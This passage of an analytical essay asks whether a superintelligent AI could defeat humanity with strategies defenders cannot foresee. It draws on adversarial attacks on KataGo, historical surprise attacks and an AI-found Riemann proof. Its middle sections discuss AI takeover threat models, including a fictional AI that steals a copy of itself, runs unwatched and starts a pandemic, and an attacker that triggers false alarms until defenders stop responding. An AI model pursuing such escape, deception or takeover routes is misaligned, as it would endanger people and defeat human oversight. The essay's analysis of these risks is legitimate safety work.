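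The first attacker got KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. It won 99.9% of its games. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained another attacker against the patched version, and this one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

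This attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" (steps of search) per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker was bad at Go and lost to amateurs.

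The trick is simple enough for people to use. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the ring attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining, and the other used a different type of neural network, in case the old design was to blame. All three defences failed against newly trained attackers.

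| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on examples (December 2023 version) | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Training on examples (May 2024 version) | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring | 81% | 512 |
| New type of network | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to recapture, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. The other attacks were variations on the ring. A human who understands one variation can handle the rest, but KataGo's training didn't carry over from one to the next.

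The defences did make attacks take more compute. The attacker that won 81% of games against the retrained KataGo won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much, though another attacker, from the final round of retraining, still won 42% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But the developers were in effect defending against a list of known attacks, and KataGo kept losing to attacks that weren't on it, from opponents far worse at Go than KataGo.

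### From the board to the world

These moves are examples of weak uncontainability because the Go and chess experts knew every rule the moves relied on and eventually understood many of the ideas behind them.

Move 37 fits the definition a little awkwardly. People are supposed to see why a weakly uncontainable strategy works once they are shown it, but the commentators saw the move and took it for a mistake. A strategy in Go consists of a move plus an answer to each reply, and they had seen only the first step. Brainstorming therefore helps defenders only if they can also judge the ideas they come up with. If you had asked a panel of professionals beforehand to list AlphaGo's options, somebody might well have mentioned the fifth-line shoulder hit, and the others would have crossed it off.

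Surprises of this kind are probably easier to produce in board games than elsewhere. AlphaGo could practise millions of times because a simulated game of Go is a real game of Go. No simulation of a war or an economy is nearly as faithful, so an AI planning in those domains would have to rely on untested guesses, and some of its moves that seemed brilliant would be mistakes.

Other differences favour the attacker. We know only some of the rules of the physical world, so strong uncontainability is possible there, unlike in a board game. Human players also learned under very forgiving conditions. Lee could think for 15 minutes and come back for another game, and professionals have since had years to use programs to analyse any position they like. The victims of a successful attack might not get another chance, and the attacker would have no reason to explain how it worked.

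The attacks on KataGo give defenders some hope, since they suggest that an AI far better than people at nearly everything could still have a blind spot that people can exploit. But Wang and colleagues found KataGo's blind spot by training against an unchanging copy that they could query as often as they liked, and a hostile AI is unlikely to give defenders such a copy of itself. An attacker might find it easier to get a copy of the defender's AI, especially if it is a commercial product or, like KataGo, free to download.

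## Strategies that rest on facts the defender does not know

In strong uncontainability, the adversary's winning plan uses facts the defender doesn't know. This can't happen in a pure game of Go, but it can in the physical world. How likely it is depends on where the adversary gets its plan.

### Four places to look for a winning option

The simplest way to find a new strategy is to search within known rules further than anyone has before. AlphaGo found move 37 this way, and a program that searches millions of lines of software for a mistake works the same way. AI systems already do this well. However, such a search isn't strongly uncontainable, because the defender has the same rules.

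An adversary can also combine known parts in a new way. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, made Iranian uranium centrifuges spin until they failed while it fed false readings to the monitoring systems. It used no unknown science. Some people who think AI could defeat humanity expect drones, cyberweapons and engineered diseases to be enough for a good strategist who has plenty of them. Defenders should probably worry most about new combinations like these because they require no discoveries, although the adversary would still have to obtain the weapons.

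Strong uncontainability begins with regularities that nobody has discovered yet, in rich domains such as biology and human psychology. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still don't fully understand how they make people unconscious. Somebody in 1800 who had seen only ether's chemical formula would have had no reason to expect this effect. Biology almost certainly has more surprises like this, but it's much less clear that an adversary could find a useful one without years of trials.

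Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on biology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that living things set only a lower bound on what is possible. Birds showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and organisms are nowhere near the theoretical limits of strength or energy efficiency. This is a good argument that better designs exist, but we can't infer from it how hard they are to find.

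For psychology, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, an online essay, collects human feats that look impossible to most people. Trevor Rainbolt, known for working out where photographs were taken, correctly identified a picture of plain blue sky as taken in Indonesia. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender, using only a phone. The drug lord Joaquín Guzmán kept his cartel operating while he was in prison.

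Readers of the essay weren't convinced and pointed out that Rainbolt's video shows only his best guesses, that surrounded robbers have good reasons to surrender anyway, and that Guzmán had a brother running the business and suitcases of cash for the guards. The sky photograph is still decent evidence that familiar things carry information most of us can't read, but the evidence that a good enough talker could get anyone to do anything is much weaker.

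The last possible source is unknown physics, such as a force that nobody has detected. Physics has gaps, such as what dark matter is, but experimenters have tested ordinary matter at energies far above those in any living cell or computer. They would probably have detected any new force that acts on it strongly enough to be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on such a force. They write in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* that the exact technologies a superintelligence would develop are hard to predict, but that it's easier to predict they would run close to the physical limits.

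### Is this the first generation to get it right?

One argument for strong uncontainability is that we only partly understand some domains. Human psychology is complicated, and the tricks people have discovered for exploiting it have often been surprising, so there are probably more to discover.

History also makes it unlikely that ours is the first generation to know all the facts. People in the 11th century did not know those behind the air conditioner, and later generations were missing others.

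People have also been wrong about which facts they would never learn. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever discover what the stars are made of, which was reasonable, since nobody could fetch a sample. But Joseph von Fraunhofer had already mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight, and in 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that such lines can be used to identify the elements present.

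Some domains, however, are understood well enough that we can rule things out with confidence. Chemistry is the usual example. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons but don't change nuclei, so no mixture of ordinary reagents will turn lead into gold, no matter how intelligent the chemist is.

Nobody can turn lead into gold with chemical reagents, but a particle accelerator can do it. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lead nuclei that narrowly miss each other sometimes lose three protons and become gold. A defender who remembers the limit as "nobody can turn lead into gold" is therefore relying on a limit that an adversary with an accelerator could break.

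The historical argument is also weaker for physics than it looks. When Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, cannonballs kept landing where Newton's theory predicted. A new theory has to agree with the old one wherever people have already measured carefully, so it mostly creates new options in conditions nobody has tested. In the 11th century, nearly all conditions were untested. Today, much less of physics and chemistry is untested, but a great deal of biology and psychology still is.

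The absence of visible aliens provides another limit, though a weak one. If physics allowed ships to travel faster than light to places nobody had visited before, civilisations from a much larger part of the universe could have reached us by now. We don't see any, which is some evidence that no such ship is possible, but there may be no other civilisations to build one. The argument also applies only to discoveries whose effects would be visible from other stars. It doesn't rule out an undiscovered way to spread a disease or manipulate a voter, and a defender on Earth has more reason to fear discoveries of that kind.

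### How Yudkowsky and Soares argue it

Chapter 6 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *We'd Lose*, discusses how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone, whether its imagined weapons would break the laws of physics, and whether it would need a long time to gain a decisive advantage. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the book's case that a superintelligence could draw on areas of science and technology that humans do not yet understand, think thousands of times faster than people, remember far more and copy itself in minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the resulting battle to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military".

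A cavalry officer in 1825 would have understood much of that firepower. He would have seen the danger of a machine gun if somebody had described it to him, because he already knew what guns did. A radar-guided missile would have been harder for him to understand, since nobody demonstrated radio waves until the 1880s. But the machine guns alone would have been enough to destroy his regiment. The comparison is good evidence that a technological gap can decide a battle, but weaker evidence that the loser must be unable to understand the weapons.

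The book's own story has a similar pattern. Its fictional AI, Sable, steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Defenders can already name all these steps and guard against them. Sable later invents microscopic self-replicating factories, which no engineer today could build. Kraus objects that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that the obstacles Sable overcomes are opportunities to stop a real AI, for example by improving security at AI companies and laboratories. This is a fair objection to the story, but it is less effective against the general argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which route a real superintelligence would take.

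### What the Aztecs were missing

The chapter also compares humanity with conquered peoples. The best-known conquest is that of the Aztec Empire, where Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519 with a few hundred men, steel, horses and guns. It looks at first like a case of strong uncontainability, because one side used weapons the other had never seen.

The timeline in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* complicates this. By July 1520 the people of the capital, Tenochtitlan, had rebelled and besieged the Spaniards in the imperial palace. Cortés and his men fought their way out overnight with heavy losses. By then the Aztecs had learned enough about guns and horses to drive the Spaniards out.

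Cortés won because he found allies. He took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city that was already considering a rebellion, and launched a general uprising against the Aztecs. Some city-states joined him, while others stayed loyal or tried to remain neutral. Most of the army that captured Tenochtitlan in 1521 was indigenous. An Aztec ruler would have easily understood an alliance of discontented subjects, so this part of the plan combined known elements in a new way.

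Smallpox also did enormous damage. The Aztecs did lack the relevant facts here, but so did Cortés, who knew nothing about viruses. He benefited from the epidemic without having planned it.

The conquest therefore supports only the claim that a small group with some better equipment, good political judgement and a great deal of luck defeated a much larger society, not that the Aztecs met a strategy they couldn't have understood. This should worry a defender too. But the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, so we can't learn from this case what a gap in intelligence would do.

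### Thinking and everything else

The comparison between centuries has the same problem, because the 21st century differs from the 11th in much more than the quality of its thinking. It has more than 8 billion people, compared with perhaps 300 million, along with factories, precise instruments and the results of centuries of experiments. An 11th-century genius who worked out how an air conditioner operates would still have needed airtight metal pipes, a motor, a suitable gas and electricity. A lone human in a forest would lose to a tiger, and people defeat tigers mostly with equipment that somebody else made.

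The reply is that how people use such resources depends on their thinking. Somebody had to choose which experiments to run and what to build from the results. Iron ore and coal were in the ground for all of human history before anyone used them to make a steam engine. On this view, population and industry matter mainly because they provide more thinkers and carry out their decisions, and a superintelligence could do the thinking much better.

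Both sides are partly right, as the history of the dark lines in sunlight shows. Fraunhofer mapped the lines in 1814, but nobody explained them properly for another 45 years. A better thinker could probably have shortened that delay, since the main clue was already in print. But Kirchhoff and Bunsen still had to do the experiment their reasoning suggested, which was to heat substances in a flame and compare their spectra with the Sun's.

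An AI would also start from a better position than the 11th-century genius, because the world already has metal pipes, electricity, contract laboratories and millions of published papers. If the facts it needed were implicit in existing results, it might find them by thinking alone. If nobody had done the relevant experiment, it would have to do it or get somebody else to do it. The objection from accumulated resources is therefore strongest where existing data are poor.

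### Proofs that people can check but not follow

The missing facts discussed so far could be explained to the defender. A more worrying possibility is a strategy that the defender could not understand even after an honest explanation, just as Vinge's goldfish could not understand the modern world.

Mathematics provided a test in 2026. At the start of the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with its model Claude. It was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and came without a paper for people to read.

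Volunteers checked the proof within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof-checking programs then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved to reject false proofs.

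But knowing that the proof was correct didn't help anyone understand it. The Association for Human Mathematics complained in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could reasonably claim to understand it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (August 2026), Fields Medalist Terence Tao had warned that a verified proof of a major result might arrive before anyone could explain it.

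The proof doesn't fit neatly into either kind of uncontainability. It uses only the accepted rules of mathematics, so the experts weren't missing any facts, yet they had the whole proof and couldn't see why it worked. Much of the problem was its length. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, which would take 600 days to read at 100 pages a day.

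An unfamiliar style may have added to the difficulty. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared human and AI proofs of results in Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each proof cited. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human ones. People have understood this geometry for more than 2,000 years, so a proof can look foreign without containing any idea too deep for people.

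Mathematicians quickly began to make sense of the Riemann proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divided it into 14 components and located the difficulty in one hard estimate, followed by two familiar steps. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that built on other people's simplifications but left one arithmetic bound unproved. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist quoted in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), expected that distilling the ideas would take years.

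This looks much more like a long lesson than like the goldfish's situation. There may still be ideas that humans could never grasp, but the most famous AI proof so far isn't one. For a defender, though, an explanation that takes years may be as useless as no explanation.

Explanations also require people who want to produce them. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which comes through a long process of talks, discussions and simplifications. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. That is true, and the practice is safe in mathematics because a theorem has no effects beyond its statement, whereas a machine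 or a drug can have effects that nobody thought to mention.

Some institutions now test understanding separately from correctness. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video with each submission for its 2027 meeting. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding them. Its *Author Video Instructions* require an author to present the work in person for 20 to 30 minutes and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

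Neither safeguard works well for plans that act on the physical or social world. Lean can check a proof because mathematics has written rules and because experts agreed beforehand on a short, exact statement of what the proof had to show. Nobody has a complete set of rules for how a human body or an economy will react, or an exact definition of "this plan will hurt nobody". A STOC-style talk would show whether the planners understood their reasoning, but people can explain a plan clearly and still be wrong about what it will do. If a plan relies on an undiscovered fact about biology, the only reliable way to check it may be to test it on a living organism.

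## Surprise attacks between human opponents

Armies have often surprised equally clever opponents, so a defender can miss an attack even when the attacker is no smarter. Historians of these attacks mostly find that somebody on the defending side had already thought of the option the attacker used, but others thought it unlikely, expected it somewhere else, or did not act in time.

### Signals and noise

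In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, gave the study of surprise attacks the terms "signal" and "noise". She called evidence a signal if it pointed to what the enemy was about to do, and noise if it pointed elsewhere. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, and Wohlstetter wrote that the United States had never had "so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy" (quoted in the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*).

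But no single person or agency had all the signals at once. Only a few officials saw the decoded messages, and only briefly, and each assumed the others would read them the same way. Three alerts earlier in the year had been false alarms. Wohlstetter compared people who look back on such a disaster to someone who reads the last page of a detective story first and then finds the clues easy to spot.

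The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the book's foreword. In a passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he described "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". An option that nobody has studied looks strange and therefore seems improbable, so planners don't study it. It then stays strange, however likely it is. Schelling thought this "poverty of expectations" was a greater danger than a lack of skill at reading signals.

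The political scientist Richard Betts was even less hopeful. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) he argued that no reorganisation of the intelligence services would prevent such failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He thought the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or planning for the worst case, were impractical or created new problems.

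Betts also repeats a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year people came to him predicting war, and every year he told them there wouldn't be one. He was wrong only about the two world wars, which gave him a success rate of about 96%.

Ephraim Kam, an Israeli scholar, compared eleven attacks in his book *Surprise Attack* (1988), starting with Germany's invasion of Denmark and Norway in April 1940. He too concluded that surprise is more or less inevitable. INSS's *Strategic Surprise* (2025) quotes his account, in which the victim misjudges when, where or how the attack will come. A government can therefore be surprised even when it is certain that war is coming.

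### Pearl Harbor

The American government was in this position in late 1941. On 27 November the Navy Department sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" that named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets, but not Hawaii.

In January 1941 the Navy Secretary, Frank Knox, wrote that a war with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, and he listed bombers and torpedo planes first among the dangers. In March two air commanders in Hawaii described a dawn attack by planes from carriers less than 300 miles away, which is roughly what happened on 7 December. But according to the CIA review, none of the last-minute estimates included Pearl Harbor.

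The army's commander in Hawaii responded to the November warnings by guarding against sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, radar operators saw the first wave about 50 minutes before it arrived. The officer on duty assumed the planes were American bombers due from California.

One part of the Japanese plan did rely on something new. In November 1940, 21 British biplanes attacked the Italian fleet in harbour at Taranto and put three battleships out of action with torpedoes. The raid made American officers worry about Pearl Harbor, but a torpedo dropped from a plane could plunge 100 feet before levelling out, and Pearl Harbor was only about 40 feet deep.

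In February 1941 the head of the US Navy told the fleet's commander that torpedo planes needed at least 75 feet of water. A letter in June warned that this assumption was no longer safe, but still described an attack in deeper water as much more likely. The fleet did not install torpedo nets, partly because they would have obstructed its ships. The Japanese, meanwhile, fitted their torpedoes with wooden fins that kept them from diving so deep.

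The Americans had imagined the attack, but by December they expected it elsewhere. They had also considered the torpedoes and largely dismissed them. The fins on the torpedoes came closest to being an option they had not imagined, but an American torpedo expert would probably have understood them at a glance, so this was weak uncontainability at most.

### The Concept

In 1973 Israel's military intelligence relied on the assumption that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't go to war without Egypt. This assumption became known as "the Concept".

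This had been a fair description of Egyptian thinking until late 1972, when President Anwar Sadat decided to fight without the aircraft. He planned to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land narrow enough for his anti-aircraft missiles to protect, and use it to restart diplomacy. The Israelis were right that Egypt couldn't win a full-scale war, but Sadat's more limited plan didn't depend on winning one.

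Israel could see the Egyptian and Syrian armies gathering. Gat (2024) describes in *Strategic Surprise—Always?* how Israeli analysts explained the buildup away. Egypt regularly held large exercises, so its buildup looked like another one. Israel had shot down 12 Syrian planes on 13 September, so the analysts presumed Syria was afraid of an Israeli attack. Both explanations were reasonable, and the deployments fitted them as well as they fitted an invasion.

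A false alarm in May 1973 made it harder to persuade Israeli commanders of the danger in October. Betts reports that the Israeli command had rated an attack more likely in May than it did in October, but none came then. The chief of staff, David Elazar, who had taken the danger seriously, complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. In October he was right but couldn't persuade his colleagues.

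The night before the war, an Egyptian source close to Sadat warned Israel that it was coming but gave the wrong hour. The Israelis expected the attack around sunset on 6 October, and it began at two in the afternoon. Egyptian engineers then used high-pressure water pumps to cut through the sand wall along the canal in a few hours. The Israelis had expected this to take at least a day.

Apart from the pumps, little here was unimagined. Israel had spent years preparing for an Egyptian crossing, and expected it at the wrong time.

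### The plan Israel already had

On 7 October 2023, about 4,000 Hamas fighters broke through the barrier around Gaza at some 30 places, killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, cites reports that Israeli intelligence had obtained the plan for the attack at least a year earlier and code-named it "Jericho Wall". In July 2023, an Israeli analyst warned that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of it. In February of that year, a serving Israeli general had published his worries about a surprise invasion, according to Aviation Week's *Strategic Surprise Scrambles Defense Outlook In Fraught Decade*.

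The officers who received such reports mostly accepted them as accurate, but thought Hamas couldn't carry out anything so ambitious. Days before the attack, intelligence estimated that Hamas could breach the barrier in a few places at most.

Wirtz argues that they pictured Hamas fighting an alert Israeli army, against which the plan was indeed hopeless. They didn't ask what would happen if the army wasn't there, and on the morning of a religious holiday the units on the border were at half strength. Wirtz connects this with the strategist Michael Handel's paradox that the riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, which makes it less risky.

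Gat is more sympathetic to the analysts. In INSS's *What explains the October 7 surprise?* (2025), he points out that armies keep plans for many contingencies and carry out very few. Hamas had stayed out of recent fighting between Israel and another Palestinian group, so it seemed to want quiet. Its exercises seemed meant to keep its fighters keen.

Even an analyst who found all this convincing might have wanted to take precautions. In his reply to Gat in INSS's *Strategic Surprise*, Avner Barnea argues that the officers on duty that night considered how likely an attack was but not how bad it would be. If C is the harm an alert would cause and L is the loss it would prevent, the alert is worth ordering whenever the probability of an attack is higher than C / L. Waking the troops on one border before dawn does little harm compared with losing 1,200 people, so even a small probability of attack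 would have justified waking them.

The calculation leaves out some drawbacks of an alert. As Elazar found, a commander who raises a false alarm can lose the credibility needed for the next alert. An alert can also show the enemy how much you know. Gat thinks the decision not to raise the alert, made to protect intelligence sources, was perhaps the most important single cause of the disaster. Schelling had compared intelligence of this kind to a string of pearls too precious to wear.

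In this case, Israel had imagined the attack (with the enemy's help) and dismissed it.

### The 9/11 Commission

The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, listed failures of policy, capabilities and management in its 2004 report, but called the failure of imagination the most important. It recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination".

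According to *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown* (Bar, 2025), US intelligence agencies had no orders to look for plots to use hijacked airliners as weapons. Airlines assumed that hijackers wanted to land and negotiate, so they taught their crews to cooperate.

But plenty of individuals had thought of attacking with an airliner. A Tom Clancy novel from 1994 ends with a pilot crashing a 747 into the Capitol. American air defence planners had run exercises in which terrorists used a hijacked plane as a weapon, though they assumed the plane would come from abroad, which would have given them more time.

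The Commission's explanation of what it meant by imagination included leaders' failure to understand how serious the threat was. They had already heard about the danger but gave it too little weight, so the disagreement with Wohlstetter and Betts is smaller than it sounds. An idea in a novel or in one planner's exercise does little to protect a country until someone who can order changes to cockpit doors takes it seriously.

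Once people saw the strategy, they understood it quickly. Passengers on the fourth plane learned by phone what had happened to the other planes and attacked their hijackers less than two hours after the first plane hit.

### How much is a place on the list worth?

It is easy to show that somebody had thought of an attack before it happened. As the History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* notes, American intelligence in 1941 also pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines as possible targets. If Japan had attacked Panama, historians would have found the memo about Panama. A long enough list of possible attacks will contain nearly every attack that happens and a great many that don't, and defenders can't prepare for all of them.

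The finding still matters because the two kinds of failure have different remedies. Before 7 October, the Israelis already had the attack plan in a file and needed a reason to act on it. More brainstorming might only have produced the same plan.

Gat lists 13 wars of the 20th century that began with an attempt at strategic surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and reports that every attempt succeeded. The victims included democracies and dictatorships, with good intelligence services and bad ones. Gat infers that groupthink or arrogance can't be the main explanation, because those vary from case to case, while the attempts succeeded every time.

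Gat's list omits the invasion of Denmark and Norway, which Kam began with. More importantly, an attacker who sees that the defender is ready can call off the attack, leaving no war to list. Gat finds little substance in this objection, but it seems stronger than that. Israel raised its alert in May 1973, and no attack came. From the outside, a warning that deters an attack looks like a false alarm. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, introduces an interview with Betts by noting that thwarted attacks on American targets far outnumber successful ones but get less attention.

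The clearest exception to Gat's rule came in February 2022, when the United States announced that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. It knew from a source inside the Kremlin. Ukraine's government, which had the most to lose, refused to believe the warning until shortly before the invasion.

### Winning the first battle

Gat's list covers how these wars began. The same 13 attacks had much more mixed results when judged by whether the attacker eventually got what it wanted.

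| Result for the attacker | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Largely succeeded | Japan on Russia (1904), China on India (1962), Israel on Egypt (1967), the Soviet Union on Czechoslovakia (1968) |
| Mixed | China on UN forces in Korea (1950), Israel on Egypt (1956), Egypt and Syria on Israel (1973) |
| Failed | Germany on the Soviet Union (1941), Japan on the United States (1941), North Korea on South Korea (1950), Iraq on Iran (1980), Argentina on the Falkland Islands (1982), Iraq on Kuwait (1990) |

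Some of these are judgement calls. Egypt was losing by the end of the 1973 war, for example, but later got the Sinai back by treaty. Even in the top row, surprise clearly decided only the 1967 war, when Israeli planes destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in one morning. Japan needed another year and a half of fighting to beat Russia, and the Soviet Union would have overrun Czechoslovakia anyway.

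Helfstein (2011), in *Backfire*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing surprise attacks between 1950 and 1990. The attacks rarely achieved their strategic aims, and the most damaging ones led to particularly bloody wars. Helfstein's explanation is that people take bigger risks to make up for a large recent loss. Another possibility is that surprise appeals most to the weaker side, as Wirtz argues, and the weaker side usually loses long wars however it starts them.

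The advantage from surprise also fades quickly. The military historian Trevor Dupuy estimated that complete surprise multiplies an attacker's combat power by about 2.2, and that the effect shrinks by a third of its initial size each day, leaving a factor of about 1.8 on the second day, 1.4 on the third and no advantage on the fourth. These figures are rough. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Combat Value of Surprise* (2016), he based them on his own judgement and never tested them against his data, though the institute's president later ran his own tests. If the figures are about right, an attacker with a third of the defender's strength would be the weaker side even on the first day.

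Countries attacked by surprise usually recovered by giving up ground while they built new forces. Badsey recounts in *Military Strategies and the Unexpected Expansion of Conflicts* that the United States had built more than a thousand new warships by 1945. But a country can recover this way only if it survives the first attack. Wohlstetter, writing in the age of the hydrogen bomb, thought the advantage had shifted towards the surprise attacker since 1941.

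### When the attacker is also the better thinker

A smarter attacker might succeed with a listed strategy that the defenders no longer take seriously, by encouraging them to keep ignoring it. Human attackers already do this. Hamas planned its attack through couriers and secure landlines, while its members used channels they knew Israel was listening to to talk about avoiding a war. An attacker that understood the defenders better could presumably do the same more reliably, and could also set off false alarms until nobody responded to them. The failures that Wohlstetter and Betts described would then become more common, even if the defenders' list were complete.

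The finding that most surprises were on somebody's list is less likely to carry over, because it comes from wars between people who knew much the same science and had similar weapons. The atomic bomb is perhaps the best example of what happens when one side is ahead. According to Bar, Japan's leaders knew of the idea but thought it wasn't feasible. They could have corrected that mistake only by learning a good deal more physics and engineering. An attacker with a larger lead in knowledge could have more options that the defender had listed but wrongly dismissed, as well as some that weren't on any list.

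We also shouldn't take too much comfort from how often surprise attacks backfire, because many of the attackers in the bottom row of the table lost by misjudging how their victims would respond. Argentina didn't expect Britain to send a fleet 8,000 miles to recover the Falklands. A better thinker should make fewer mistakes like this, and might wait until its first strike would be enough to win. But better thinking wouldn't have given Japan the shipyards to match America's.

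The most useful precedent for a defender may be what Israel did on the Golan Heights in the week before the 1973 war. Its analysts still thought Syria wouldn't attack, but the army could see how many tanks were across the border and knew it had no room to retreat. It sent another armoured brigade, raising the number of Israeli tanks there from 77 to 177. Gat believes the Golan was saved by this brigade and a reserve brigade whose base the army had moved forward during the false alarm that spring. The extra tanks helped even though the analysts had misread Syria's intentions, but they would have been no use against an attack elsewhere.

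## How far skill makes up for missing pieces in chess

An AI that set out to defeat humanity would probably begin with far fewer resources than its opponents, and chess gives a rough measure of how much skill can make up for that. A strong player can give a weaker one odds by starting without a knight, a rook or a queen. The handicap at which they score equally shows how much material their difference in skill makes up for. Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points.

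### An amateur with an extra queen

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He argued that there was little point in discussing the details, because you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested this by playing games in which Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, started with missing pieces. titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. In an ordinary game, the Elo formula would give titotal about one chance in a million.

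Stockfish lost nine of the ten games it played without its queen. Without its two bishops, it won two games and lost two. A missing rook helped titotal much less, although a rook is worth only a point less than two bishops. titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one, and played about 30 more before winning one. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so Stockfish effectively had equal forces during the opening.

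titotal's method was to avoid obvious blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. With an extra queen, titotal started with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Once the knights and bishops were gone, the score was 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

But Stockfish was the wrong opponent for this test. It looks for the move that does best against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses to perfect replies, so it tends to choose the one that loses most slowly. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* noticed that in lost endgames Stockfish's king often runs away to delay checkmate, which leaves its other pieces without help and makes the win easy.

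A strong human in the same position would complicate the game and wait for a mistake. Another reader pointed to the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who gave away his queen in every game of a series on Chess.com and still reached a 2500 rating. A third wondered whether somebody could train an engine on the huge databases of online games to specialise in trapping people.

### Playing for mistakes

The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a free engine based on AlphaZero's design, have since done something close to this. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs their odds bots on his home computers, describes the bots' history in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (2025).

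For the first year, the bots used an ordinary network with a setting called contempt, which makes the search expect weaker replies. The network handled some handicaps badly. When a bishop was missing, for example, it seemed to judge positions as if the bishop were still there, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). The volunteers then trained new networks on 100,000 to 500,000 games each, in which one side started short of material against a program that imitates human players, so the networks could learn which mistakes people tend to make.

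The search also had to change. The longer an ordinary search runs, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best reply, until it evaluates every trap as if the opponent will see through it. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) prevents this. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, it freezes the proportions in which it has tried each reply and draws later replies at random in those proportions. If it has tried the right reply six times and a natural-looking mistake four times, it keeps giving the mistake a 40% chance. Its search for its own moves keeps improving as before.

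Joshi tried both kinds of search without a queen, against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

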